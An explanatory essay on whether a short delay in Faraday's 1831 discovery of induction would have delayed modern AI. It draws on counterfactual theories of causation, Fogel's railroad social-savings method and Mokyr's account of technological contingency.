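# Could a small delay in an early technology have caused a large delay in AI?

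## The argument and the chain of inventions behind AI

Today's AI consists mostly of large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers step by step as it works through examples. This takes an enormous amount of calculation, which only modern chips make practical. Those chips came out of a long line of work, first on electricity and magnetism and later on electronics and computing, that began well before anyone tried to build a thinking machine.

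In 1831 the English experimenter Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, in which a changing magnetic field drives a current through a nearby wire. If nobody had discovered it until 1841, when would the AI of 2026 have arrived?

With electricity ten years late, AI might still have arrived in 2026 if something else was holding up the later steps. It might have arrived in 2036, or generations later if the late start had left every following period with fewer engineers and less to build on. AI could not exist without electricity, but that fact alone doesn't establish how much later AI would have arrived. A ten-year delay in an indispensable discovery can delay its successors by ten years, by two, or not at all.

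### From the compass needle to deep learning

Induction is upstream of the electric generator, meaning that the generator builds on it, and AI is a long way downstream of both. In outline, the main steps between Faraday's time and the present are these:

| Date | Discovery or invention | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | Hans Christian Oersted, a Danish physicist, finds that an electric current deflects a compass needle | Electromagnets, and a reason to look for the reverse effect |
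| 1831 | Faraday finds the reverse effect, induction | Generators, transformers and James Clerk Maxwell's mathematical theory of electromagnetism |
| 1887–88 | Heinrich Hertz produces the electromagnetic waves that Maxwell had predicted | Radio, whose engineers wanted better detectors and amplifiers |
| 1904–06 | The vacuum tube | Electronics: switching and amplifying currents with no moving parts |
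| 1936 | The theory of computation, above all Alan Turing's universal machine | A mathematical account of what any computer can do |
| 1945 | ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer | Calculation about a thousand times faster than on electromechanical machines |
| 1947 | The transistor | Small, reliable switches in place of tubes |
| 1958–59 | The integrated circuit | Many transistors on one chip, and in time billions |
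| 1999–2007 | Graphics chips, at first for video games and later for general calculation | Thousands of simple calculations at once, at low cost |
| 2012 | Deep learning: a many-layered neural network, trained on graphics chips, wins a major image-recognition contest | Large language models, about a decade later |

The actual history was less orderly than a chain of ten steps. *The Universal Tech Tree*, an Asterisk essay by the maker of an interactive map of the history of technology, counts more than 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections on that map. They form a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows that never loops back on itself. Several branches lead to computers. One runs from silk weaving through the punched cards of the Jacquard loom to the tabulating machines of the 1890 United States census. Another runs through glass tubes of glowing gas to the first vacuum tube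 in 1904, which the essay describes as the basis of the electronics industry and of all but the earliest computers. Deep learning had its own branch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts sixty years of research behind it, during which people declared the approach dead many times.

The arrows on such a map are also weaker links than the argument for a large delay requires. The map's maker drew one wherever a source described an invention as an improvement, evolution, application or consequence of an earlier one. For example, a line of arrows leads from Samuel Colt's revolver to the movie camera, through an astronomer's "photographic revolver" of 1874, but the movie camera would surely have been invented without Colt's revolver.

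### Four premises

To get from a ten-year delay in 1831 to a delay of many decades in AI, one has to hold four things:

1. Each link in the chain was a gate for the next.
2. Had the actual discoverer missed a discovery, nobody else would have made it at once.
3. The later links had no slack in which the delay could disappear.
4. The delay would have grown on its way down the chain.

A gate is a prerequisite without which nobody could build a later technology by any route available at the time. One gate for the aeroplane was an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines existed from about 1880, so *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, puts the earliest feasible powered flight in the late 1880s.

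Some links in the chain to AI pass this test more easily than others. The transistor does well as a gate for modern chips. *The Long-lived Transistor* (Keyes, 2009) found that nothing had displaced it in half a century, although this is only suggestive, since an established technology also discourages work on its rivals. Materials science was in turn a gate for the transistor. Scientists proposed semiconductor amplifiers in the 1920s but did not understand the materials well enough to make them, according to Computer History Museum's *Inventing the Transistor*. The electronic computer was not a gate for the transistor, and the two lines of work joined later. Bell Labs wanted semiconductor devices to replace unreliable tubes and switches in the telephone system, according to Computer History Museum's *1947*, and would have wanted them with or without ENIAC.

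The theory of computation supports the first premise least. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, a reader asked the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram how long digital computers would have been delayed if Turing had died before publishing. Wolfram (2016) replied that the first computers came from engineers who were trying to improve calculators. The mathematician John von Neumann later connected Turing's theory with those machines. Wolfram thinks this connection mattered for computer science as a field, but that digital computers did not require it. If he is right, the first premise is false as stated, though a weaker version survives, in which some of the links, including induction, were necessary for something later in the chain.

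The second premise concerns replacement time, which is how long after the actual date someone else would have made an invention if its inventor had not. For induction it looks short, because the American scientist Joseph Henry discovered it independently in 1832 (the date given in the Computer History Museum's *1831*), about a year after Faraday. To produce the ten-year delay in the opening question, one would therefore have to remove Henry from history as well as Faraday, and probably others too.

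Electronic computers may have been just as likely to be invented anyway. Matt Ridley argues in *How Innovation Works* (2020) that programmable, general-purpose electronic machines would "undoubtedly" have existed by 1945 even without the Second World War (reprinted in Cafe Hayek, 2020). "Undoubtedly" is a strong word, since Ridley says one sentence earlier that the counterfactual is hard to discern. Still, people in Germany, Britain and the United States were all working on such machines.

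Replacement times are hard to estimate from the historical record, because people stop looking for a discovery once someone publishes it. A commenter on *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that it is hard to verify that a discovery was a one-off unless the world then neglected it for a long time. The standard example is Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which several scientists rediscovered decades later.

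Slack, in the third premise, is how late a prerequisite can arrive without delaying the later technology. By Asterisk's dates, glass-blowing is about two thousand years old and the earliest evidence of an hourglass is a painting of 1338, so glass-blowing had something like a thousand years of slack for the hourglass. Induction may have had a little. Friedel (1981), in *Lines and Waves*, notes that Faraday discovered it in the same year that Maxwell, who later turned Faraday's ideas into mathematics, was born. If Faraday had made the discovery in 1841 instead, Maxwell would still have been a child. Slack also builds up when a device is feasible but nobody will pay for it. *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, treats the lack of a market as a second barrier beside technical impossibility.

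A large delay in AI requires both that nobody else would soon have made the missed discovery and that there was no slack, meaning that later inventions came as soon as they were possible. These conditions are hard to combine because both depend on how fast people take up an opportunity once it exists. Marginal Revolution, drawing on a survey of inventions that the writer Brian Potter made with the AI model Claude, concludes that most useful technologies appear quite quickly once they are possible. If so, an upstream delay does reach the later technology because there is little slack, but the delay is short because rivals are quick too. The Roots of Progress describes a slower process, in which a wait of several decades between possibility and invention was unremarkable in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In that case a discovery could stay missed for a long time, but the inventors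 downstream would often have had decades to spare. Slow rivals and quick successors are possible together, since few people studied electricity in the 1830s and a great many worked in electronics by the 1950s, but anyone arguing for a large delay has to show this for each link in the chain.

The last term is the delay ratio, which is the years of downstream delay divided by the years of upstream delay. If a ten-year delay in the 1830s delayed AI by five years, the ratio would be 0.5. If it delayed AI by fifty years, the ratio would be 5. The delay shrinks if the ratio is below 1, stays the same length if it is 1, and grows if it is above 1.

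### Ten years in, ten years out

Grant the first three premises in full. Write *t* for the year in which a gate opens and *w* for the years of work that can begin only then. A technology with several gates arrives when the slowest of these lines of work is complete:

*T* = max(*t*₁ + *w*₁, *t*₂ + *w*₂, …)

A gate's slack *s* is the gap between *T* and that gate's *t* + *w*. If the gate opens *D* years late, the technology arrives max(0, *D* − *s*) years late, so with no slack it arrives the full *D* years late. If that technology is itself a gate with no slack, the next one also arrives *D* years late, and so on through the chain, however many links it has. In such a chain, discovering induction ten years late, in 1841, would move the transistor to 1957, the deep-learning breakthrough to 2022 and the AI of 2026 to 2036.

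If the working times stay the same, the delay ratio can't exceed 1 under any arrangement of gates, because *D* − *s* is never more than *D*. So the claim that the delay in AI could be large depends entirely on the fourth premise. For the delay to grow, the later work has to take longer *because* the start was late.

From the discovery of induction in 1831 to the AI of 2026 took 195 years. If induction had come ten years later and AI fifty years later, the gap would have been 235 years, about a fifth longer. This could have happened if, for instance, a delayed technology had missed a period of unusually favourable conditions, such as wartime funding, that ended regardless of the delay. But the claim that later research would have taken longer is a separate one, and it doesn't follow from the fact that AI needed induction.

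### Who claims that small shifts grow

No particular author makes the full argument as it applies to Faraday's time. The closest to a direct statement of the growth premise is about speeding up recent AI research, not delaying it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, opposes work that advances AI capabilities, even where others would soon have done the same work, because "getting small steps of progress slightly earlier can have large downstream effects". The post argues that AI capabilities tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until researchers exhaust the current direction, so a small gain early on the curve becomes a large one later. By the same logic, a small early setback should become a large one. The post illustrates its claim with a hypothetical graph and offers no data.

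LessWrong readers objected in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. One calculated that the "small" early increase in the graph was equivalent to a third to a half of the time remaining before the danger point. The more fundamental objection was that "exponentials are memoryless", so moving an exponential forward to where it would have been in a year makes every later milestone come only one year sooner.

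One of the post's authors replied that the graph was only an aid to intuition, and gave an example: an extra $2 billion invested today, compounding at 20% a year, will be far more than $2 billion in ten years. That is correct, but the field's lead in time does not grow with the money. Suppose the field starts with $10 billion. The extra investment lifts it to $12 billion, which it would have reached anyway a year later. After ten years, the field has $74 billion with the extra investment and $62 billion without it, so the gap has grown from $2 billion to $12 billion. But without the extra investment, the field still reaches $74 billion in year eleven, exactly one year later.

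It is easy to make the same mistake with computer hardware. The number of transistors on a leading chip doubles roughly every two years, a rule of thumb known as Moore's law (Popular Science, *The small, mighty, world-changing transistor turns 75*). If the whole curve ran ten years late, the chips of any given year would have one thirty-second as many transistors, which looks ruinous for AI but is still only a ten-year delay. One LessWrong commenter allowed that early shifts might grow under some other model, such as hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level, but nobody in the exchange worked out such a model.

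One can just as easily imagine a delay that shrinks. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world without the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investment starts far more slowly there, and the first model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) comes years late. Then the large technology firms notice that bigger models work better, spend billions on the better hardware available in 2027, and mostly catch up. The essay acknowledges that this scenario is not evidence.

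A historian's judgement is stronger evidence, though on a narrower question. In *Does a counterfactual history of the PC still lead us to the same place?*, a post to a mailing list for historians of computing, Thomas Haigh saw much less flexibility in where personal computing ended up than in the paths that led there. Haigh thinks that if Linux or IBM's OS/2 had beaten Windows in the 1990s, people in about 2005 would still have been using much the same kind of machine. But Haigh assumes that hardware would have improved at roughly the same pace throughout, which anyone who expects an early delay to grow must deny.

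## What it means for one invention to depend on another

Haigh's judgement about the personal computer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had gone differently. The argument about Faraday and AI consists largely of counterfactuals. Nobody can observe the alternative history, which raises the question of what could make a counterfactual true.

David Lewis's theory is the best known and most fully developed of those that use counterfactuals to explain causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) considered all the ways history might have gone, which philosophers call possible worlds, and ranked them by how closely they resemble the actual one. In his theory, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than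 any world with A but not C.

To work out what would have happened if Faraday had missed induction in 1831, we keep history exactly as it was until shortly before the discovery, make the smallest change that prevents it, and follow the consequences from there. Lewis accepts that this change may break a law of nature, because a small violation just before the discovery preserves more of actual history than a different past would.

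One event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not always required. In his view, one event causes another if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. The last event in such a chain may not depend on the first.

### A backup in Paris

The transistor shows how this can happen. Physicists at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, demonstrated one to laboratory officials on 23 December 1947 and announced it publicly in June 1948. According to the Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?*, two German physicists in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built much the same kind of amplifier early in 1948. IEEE Spectrum's *Brothers of Invention* reports that they did so before AT&T's announcement.

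Suppose that if Bell Labs had failed, a French industry would have grown up around the Paris device and produced the integrated circuit at about the same time. In that case, the integrated circuit of 1958 did not depend on Bell Labs' transistor. Yet the transistor was surely one of its causes, since the integrated circuit came out of the industry that Bell's device had started. Philosophers call this pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, think that such backups refute the simple view that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened.

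Lewis's chains can handle this example. The French transistor effort had ended long before 1958, because the government lost interest and the two inventors went back to Germany to do other work, according to Newswise's *How Europe Missed the Transistor*. If the American transistor industry had vanished in 1957, no French industry would have replaced it, so the integrated circuit depended on the American industry. That industry depended on Bell's device. These two dependences form a chain, so Bell's transistor counts as a cause of the integrated circuit, even though the integrated circuit would have been invented without it.

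Chains of dependence don't identify the cause when a backup stays ready until the last moment. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. If any link in Suzy's chain were removed, Billy's rock would break the bottle instead.

In the spring of 1948 the Paris device was in the same position as Billy's rock. If Bell Labs had dropped the project the day before its announcement, engineers would presumably still have learned from Paris, perhaps some months later, that a small piece of germanium could amplify a signal. Nothing Bell Labs did was necessary for them to learn this, but its work did affect when they learned it. Lewis came to think that a theory of causation must account for when an effect would have happened, as well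 as whether it would have.

### Causing and hastening

Suppose instead that without Bell Labs the integrated circuit would have come in 1960. Whether Bell's transistor caused the integrated circuit or only hastened it depends on whether an integrated circuit in 1960 would have been the same event at a later date or a different event. Lewis thinks that people have no settled rule for this. He once postponed a seminar talk from October to December and still regarded it as the same talk. But most people would say that hanging caused the death of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly, even though he would have died eventually, because the later death would have been a different one.

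People also tend to call something a cause of an event if it made the event happen earlier, but not if it made the event happen later. Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, describes a forest that gets heavy rain in April and electrical storms in May and June. Lightning sets the forest on fire in June, but without the rain it would have burned in May. The rain delayed the fire, but it would be absurd to say that the rain caused it. If there had been no rain and lightning had burned the forest in May, people would call that lightning the cause of the fire without asking whether the forest would have burned in June anyway. Bennett concludes that to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never".

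If these judgements are right, they are a serious problem for Lewis's 1973 theory. The theory implies that the rain didn't cause the June fire only if that fire would still have happened without the rain, at an earlier date, which would make the May fire and the June fire the same event. But it implies that the lightning caused the May fire only if a fire in June would have been a different event, so it can't imply both judgements.

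Bennett's definition has exceptions, some of which Bennett points out. In one, a massage dislodges a blood clot that would have killed a patient within ten minutes, but it also starts another process that kills the patient two hours later. The massage both delayed and caused the death. Bennett treats such cases as minor complications, but "rather than later or never" does not fit this death, which would have come sooner without the massage.

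Penelope Mackie (1992) explained the lopsidedness by the relation between delaying and preventing, an idea that Lewis took up. The April rain prevented a fire in May that would have left little to burn in June. It thereby made way for the June fire, so it may well have both prevented a fire and caused one. People who assume that it can't have done both will say that it prevented one. Mackie's idea explains why people are reluctant to call the rain a cause, but it doesn't show that they are right.

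Lewis would count anything that moves an event's date forward or back as one of its causes. The obvious objection is that this makes almost everything a cause. A distant planet's gravity, for example, alters the path of Suzy's rock and so imperceptibly alters the breaking of the bottle. Lewis replies that people may ignore negligible differences, and that Suzy's throw and Billy's are separated by a large difference of degree.

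### Measuring delay without defining causes

If being a cause is partly a matter of degree, a historian of technology may as well ask to what degree a discovery caused AI. Under Bennett's phrase "later or never", a discovery counts as a cause if AI would never have existed without it, but also if it brought AI forward by only six months. We therefore learn almost nothing about how long AI would have been delayed without Faraday's discovery from knowing that the discovery was a cause of AI.

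Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single relation of cause and effect. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) argues that a theory of causation should describe the many ways events can be connected, including one event delaying another. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall distinguishes dependence from production, which means helping to bring something about. Bell Labs' transistor helped to produce the chips that run AI, whether or not researchers in Paris would have invented one anyway. How much later those chips would have arrived without it is a question about dependence, which evidence about production can't answer.

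The revised theory in *Causation as Influence*, which Lewis first published in 2000, is closer to what a study of delay needs. It replaces the single comparison, with the cause or without it, by a range of comparisons. One event influences another if a range of changes to the first, including changes to its date, would have led to changes in the second. For induction and AI, one could write down such a range as a timetable. The figures here are invented:

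| Discovery of induction | AI, if induction had 15 years of slack | AI, if it had no slack | AI, if each year lost cost two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 1841 | 2026 | 2036 | 2046 |
| 1851 | 2031 | 2046 | 2066 |

Induction influences AI in all three columns, but the delay ratio for a twenty-year delay is 0.25 in the first, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. Two people who agreed on a column would agree about the delay, even if one said that Faraday caused AI and the other that he hastened it.

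Some experiments suggest that people can tell "whether" from "when", although they often confuse the two. In *Identifying “when” and “whether” causation* (2025), Gong, Hou and colleagues showed 120 people videos of events such as aeroplanes taking off at a steady rate. An alarm then sounded, and in most of the videos extra flights took off, some flights vanished, or some left early or late. Viewers had to pick the right description from five. When there were extra flights, 41% answered correctly, but 37% thought that existing flights had left early. When flights had vanished, 42% answered correctly and 39% thought that they were late. Another 120 people saw the same events on a timeline, and their overall accuracy was almost 60%, compared with a little under half for the videos. A six-experiment follow-up, *Temporal and Existential Causation* (2026), attributes the difference to quick perception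 in the one case and slower counterfactual reasoning in the other.

The mistakes are understandable, because a late flight looks the same as a missing one until it arrives. Telling the two apart is harder with inventions, because history has run only once and there is no steady rate to compare it with.

### Three meanings of "depended"

The sentence "AI depended on electromagnetism" can make at least three claims. (The electromagnetic force also holds atoms together, so nothing at all would exist without it, but the sentence is about people's knowledge of electromagnetism and their use of it.)

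To say that AI depends on electrical technology may mean that no AI is physically possible without it. The evidence on that claim comes from physics and the theory of computation, not from history. The claim is doubtful. Turing's universal machine can be made of anything that can store symbols and change them by rule, and Charles Babbage was designing a general-purpose computer out of cogwheels in the 1830s. In principle, such a machine could run any program a modern chip can, given enough parts and time.

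A more modest claim is that electricity was a gate for AI, meaning that people had no available route to AI without it. Machines built from cogwheels don't refute this claim, because they are too slow. Training one of the largest language models of 2023 took something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A billion mechanical calculators, each doing one operation a second, would need about 300 million years. Testing a claim of this kind requires knowing what people at the time could make and afford, and which other designs they had. A single workable alternative would refute it. The transistor, for example, was not a gate for the electronic computer, because ENIAC ran on vacuum tubes.

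Or the sentence may mean only that AI could not have come *as early* without electromagnetism. This is the weakest of the three claims, and the only one about dates. An alternative route refutes it only if it would have been just as quick. To test the claim, we need to know how soon a substitute would have been ready and whether the next step would have been delayed until then. For example, if the Paris device could have served instead, the chip industry did not need Bell Labs' transistor, but it might still have started some months later without it.

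Even a firm answer on all three claims would leave the question about Faraday open, because each claim compares actual history with one in which the discovery never comes, and the question is about a discovery that comes ten years late. Without the discovery, anything behind a gate would never be invented, but a ten-year delay might make no difference, as in the first column of the table.

### What stays the same

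A counterfactual also depends on what one keeps fixed. Lewis's example is Julius Caesar in command in the Korean War. Keeping Caesar's own knowledge of warfare fixed leads to a very different campaign than keeping the weapons of the 1950s fixed.

For the transistor, we could choose to remove at least three different things from history. If we remove one person, such as the physicist John Bardeen, Bell Labs still has its other physicists, its germanium and its reasons for wanting the device. If we remove Bell Labs, researchers in Paris are only months behind. In either case, the first transistor arrives a little late at most.

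Removing the knowledge that both teams used, part of what the economic historian Joel Mokyr calls an epistemic base, would have had a different effect. Riordan (2005), in *How Europe missed the transistor*, attributes the double invention partly to wartime advances in purifying semiconductors such as germanium and silicon. Newswise adds that radar receivers had created the need for these advances. Without that work, both Bell Labs and the Paris team would have been delayed until somebody found another reason to purify the crystals. So one historian can say that the transistor was inevitable in the late 1940s and another that it depended on the accident of a war, and both can be right, because only the first is taking the wartime advances as given.

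Lewis's recipe is to imagine the smallest change that would delay an early discovery, but where rivals are close behind, a small change produces only a short delay. If Faraday's experiment had failed in 1831, Henry would still have been only a year behind. A ten-year delay requires a larger change, which might itself delay AI. Suppose induction was discovered late because far fewer people were studying electricity. The generator, radio and the vacuum tube would probably have come late too, but mostly because there were fewer researchers, not because induction was late. Lewis discusses the same problem with a barometer, which falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both the fall and the storm.

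To find out how much delay the late discovery of induction would have caused by itself, we have to suppose that induction stayed unknown until 1841 but that researchers' numbers, money and other knowledge were the same as in actual history.

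## How historians and economists test claims about what would have happened

In the early 1960s the American economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much difference the railroad had made by imagining the United States without it but with nearly everything else unchanged. The economist W. W. Rostow had called the railroad decisive in starting America's sustained growth. In *Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), Fogel accepted that railroads had outcompeted canals and rivers for the nation's freight, but not that this showed how much they mattered. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, explains that if railroads had been only slightly cheaper than canals, and otherwise the same, they would still have taken all the traffic, but society would have gained very little from them.

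### America without railroads

Fogel measured the gain by what he called the social saving. This is the extra amount society would have had to pay in a given year to ship exactly the same goods between the same places without railroads. Write *P*₀ for the price of the old method, *P*₁ for the price of the new one and *Q*₁ for the quantity that people buy at the new price:

Social saving = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *Q*₁

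If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

Fogel chose the year 1890 and began with farm produce shipped between regions of the United States. If horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative to railroads, the social saving would have been more than a third of national income. But canals and rivers were also available, so the saving on this trade was about 1% of national income.

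Shorter journeys within each region were harder to assess because some land would not have been farmed without a nearby railroad. Carting crops from that land by wagon could have cost several times what the crops were worth, but a railroad's annual value to a field cannot exceed the value of its harvest. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel therefore made two estimates, one that kept every shipment unchanged and one that let the country adapt to having no railroads. According to National Review, he estimated that farming would have been profitable only within about forty miles of navigable water. He planned 37 new canals totaling 5,000 miles, checking the gradients along their routes. He also improved some roads and gave up the remotest farms. With these changes, the saving from railroads within regions fell to as little as 0.8% of gross national product. When Fogel extended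 his figures to all other freight, though not to passengers, the total saving was no more than 4.7%, even without adaptation.

In an economy that grows by 4% a year, this 4.7% loss equals a delay of about fifteen months. By this estimate, an America that had never had railroads would have been little more than a year behind in 1890, some sixty years after its first lines opened. But this assumes that the economy would have grown at the same rate without railroads, and anyone who expects delays to grow over time will reject that assumption.

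The difference between a third of national income and 1% comes entirely from the choice of substitute. The loss from not having a technology is only the gap between it and the next-best one. In a similar study of American railroads, Albert Fishlow found that the main trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the social saving. They carried a large share of the traffic, but mostly along routes that already had good canals. Similarly, the billions of transistors on a modern chip are evidence that the transistor beat its alternatives, but they don't measure how far behind computing would be without it.

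However, a substitute that works for a technology's users may not work for later inventors who would have built on that technology. Canals could carry wheat, but nobody would have learned to build locomotives from them. Anyone applying Fogel's lesson to AI therefore has to ask whether each substitute could also have led to the next invention.

### What Fogel left out

Peter McClelland objected in 1968 that Fogel had assumed canals could carry far more traffic at the same cost per ton. Crowding might have raised that cost, or larger boats might have lowered it. Leunig considers this a serious criticism, since it is hard to know what a technology would have cost if people had kept improving it.

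Paul David's 1969 objection matters more for delays. Cheap transport lets firms sell over a wider area, and some of them produce more cheaply as they grow. David suggested that such spillovers could be ten times as large as the social saving. He gave no examples, but Leunig gives the example of Sears, a mail-order firm with a 786-page catalogue by 1897, which canals could not have served well. However, Leunig also reports that Nicholas Crafts and Abay Mulatu found that one kind of spillover, the gain from firms locating near each other, was small in Britain in 1911, again because canals were already good. Later estimates for the United States, which include the manufacturing growth that railroads encouraged, are much larger than Fogel's.

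In a 1978 lecture replying to his critics, Fogel conceded that his method assumed people would ship the same quantity at any price, which made his estimate of the saving too large. If shipments had fallen in proportion to the rise in price, his figure for agriculture would have been 28% lower. Fogel had wanted an upper limit to show that railroads were not indispensable, so this correction helped his case. But it doesn't answer David's objection, because the economy could have gained more than shippers saved.

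Fogel's method is also useless for the largest price changes, because it assumes that people would have bought the same quantity at the old price. Leunig calculates that when a price falls to a tenth of its old level and demand rises in proportion, the true benefit to buyers is only 26% of the social saving. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of many millions, and nobody would have paid the old price for today's quantity. Without cheap chips, people would have calculated far less and would not have trained large neural networks at all. The method therefore suits a technology with a close rival, such as Bell Labs' transistor, which was closely followed by a device developed in Paris, but not a technology with no close substitute.

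### Six tests for "Faraday ten years late"

Most historical counterfactuals have no price data to test them against. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The philosopher Veli Virmajoki discusses each criterion in *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020).

To make the claim clear, we have to specify the cause and the effect, and change one cause at a time. Here the cause is that nobody, including Henry, discovers induction before 1841, and the effect is the date when AI reaches its 2026 level. We also have to say what may change afterwards. The number of researchers and their funding stay as they were until 1841, but the number of electrical engineers in 1900 should be free to change, because a smaller profession is one way the delay could grow.

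The principles that connect cause and effect must also be consistent with one another and with the imagined change, a condition that Tetlock and Belkin call cotenability. They illustrate it with the philosopher Jon Elster's criticism of Fogel. Fogel had suggested that without railroads Americans would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster replied that if a theory of invention implies cars fifty years early, it should imply railroads too. An argument that assumes slow rivals in the 1830s but quick successors later has the same weakness unless it explains the difference.

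Virmajoki doubts that this criterion is necessary. If a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and could only have reached 4,000 by a certain time, we can still ask what would have happened if it had numbered 8,000 then. The answer is that it would have numbered 16,000 an hour later. We can likewise assume the ten-year delay, although assuming it gives no reason to think that it could easily have happened.

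Under the minimal-rewrite rule, also called historical consistency, a counterfactual should change as few established facts as possible. This excludes, for example, a Napoleon with missiles. Extinct's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* explains the rule as a way to avoid systems in which no part can change without disturbing the others. Like Lewis's smallest change, the rule favours a single failed experiment over ten years without induction, though those ten years are still a small change compared with a Europe without science.

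The connecting principles should also agree with well-established theories and statistics. Physics supports the step from induction to the generator, but no comparable theory predicts how quickly people will exploit a discovery. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, objects that history and most of the social sciences have no established laws of this kind, so the criterion would rule out nearly every counterfactual. Statistics are more helpful, because lists of multiple discoveries let us compare a ten-year delay with the usual gap between independent discoveries.

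The last criterion, projectability, requires the principles to have consequences that we can check in other cases. If delays tend to grow, fields that lost years of research to a war should have fallen even more years behind afterwards. Virmajoki warns that such tests are seldom conclusive, because a prediction may fail when some other assumption is wrong. For example, astronomers using Newton's theory predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus because they didn't yet know about Neptune. Still, the premise that a delay grows is a general claim about research, so if it is true, there should be evidence of it in cases where research stopped.

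### Long chains and second thoughts

A scenario can pass all six tests at every step and still be improbable as a whole. In Lebow's example, Mozart lives to sixty-five and develops a style that holds Romanticism in check, which weakens nationalism and so prevents both world wars. If the story has five steps, each with a probability of one half, the whole has a probability of about 3%.

This arithmetic counts against any detailed story of how AI came to be fifty years late, but less against a long delay in general, because many different stories could lead to one. Ten mutually exclusive stories, each with a probability of 3%, would together have a probability of 30%.

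After an imagined change takes effect, later developments may also return history to its original course. Historians call these developments second-order counterfactuals. Lebow cites Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, who think the Spanish Armada could have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England. They also think England would soon have thrown off Spanish rule, because the next king of Spain was much less capable and his empire was already overextended. In this scenario, a large change fades within a generation. Lebow replies that even a brief occupation might have had lasting effects that Martin and Parker did not consider.

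In technology, a second-order counterfactual might be a rush of investment once people saw what induction could do. An estimate that leaves out such responses will overstate the delay.

### Mokyr's three levels of chance

Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has the most developed theory of how differently technology could have developed. He presents it in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, a chapter of *Unmaking the West* (Tetlock, Lebow and Parker, 2006). The draft (Mokyr, 2001) already contains the full argument.

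Mokyr distinguishes a technique, which is a set of instructions for making or doing something, from its epistemic base, which is the knowledge of nature it rests on. This knowledge includes far more than science. A farmer who knows that manure improves a crop has an epistemic base, though a narrow one. At the narrowest, people know only that the technique works. Eighteenth-century doctors treated malaria with cinchona bark without knowing why it helped, and they also gave it for other fevers, where it did nothing. Such techniques tend not to lead to further improvements. With a wide base, inventors know where to look next, so one improvement leads to another.

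Chance can enter at three levels:

1. The knowledge may or may not arise.
2. Someone may or may not turn it into a technique.
3. People may or may not adopt the technique.

Mokyr compares Europe with China to judge whether the knowledge itself would have emerged without the West. Chinese scholars had described the difference between magnetic and true north by the ninth century, but they seem never to have connected magnetism with electricity. Mokyr concludes that without the West they would probably not have made the connection in historical times. The comparison is suggestive, but it is a single case, and Western influence cut it short.

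Anaesthesia shows that knowledge can go unused. Chemists first made ether in 1540, and in 1799 Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide might relieve pain during surgery. No surgeon used ether until 1842. Mokyr thinks surgeons could have started using it a century earlier, since even in the 1840s nobody understood how it worked.

Radio is an example of how chance can affect which technology is adopted. By the end of the First World War, engineers could transmit continuous waves with an electric arc, a high-frequency alternator or a vacuum tube. The tube became standard, but Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why radio could not have developed from one of the others. An alternator would have worked for broadcasting, but it could not have replaced the tubes that ENIAC used as switches, so the choice mattered more to computing than to radio.

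### Inevitable, given what?

Determinists point out that two or more people have often made the same invention independently. Surely, then, it would have come anyway. Mokyr replies that these people shared the same background knowledge. The coincidence shows that the invention was likely given that knowledge, and leaves open how likely the knowledge was. He puts this as an identity from probability theory, in which the upright bar means "given":

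P(technique) = P(technique | knowledge) × P(knowledge) + P(technique | no knowledge) × P(no knowledge)

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a civilisation had a 10% chance of understanding electromagnetism, and that it had a 95% chance of inventing the telegraph if it did and no chance otherwise. The overall chance of a telegraph would be 9.5%. Several inventors would probably have produced it in any world that had the knowledge, even though most worlds would never have had a telegraph.

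The starting date matters too. An invention that looks nearly certain ten years beforehand can look doubtful two centuries beforehand, because more steps still have to succeed. In a chain of ten steps that each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%.

Faraday and Henry both worked with Oersted's discovery of 1820, so Henry's success shows that the discovery of induction was likely after Oersted, but it isn't evidence about whether Oersted's own discovery was likely. Imagining history without Oersted's discovery, or without the battery he used, which was invented about twenty years earlier, might therefore make a stronger case for a long delay. Mokyr's theory gives little support to the argument for a large delay starting in 1831, because he thinks that what followed Oersted's discovery may have been close to inevitable. More broadly, *Unmaking the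 West* concludes from its essays that the rise of the West was easy to prevent before about 1500 and virtually impossible to stop after 1800.

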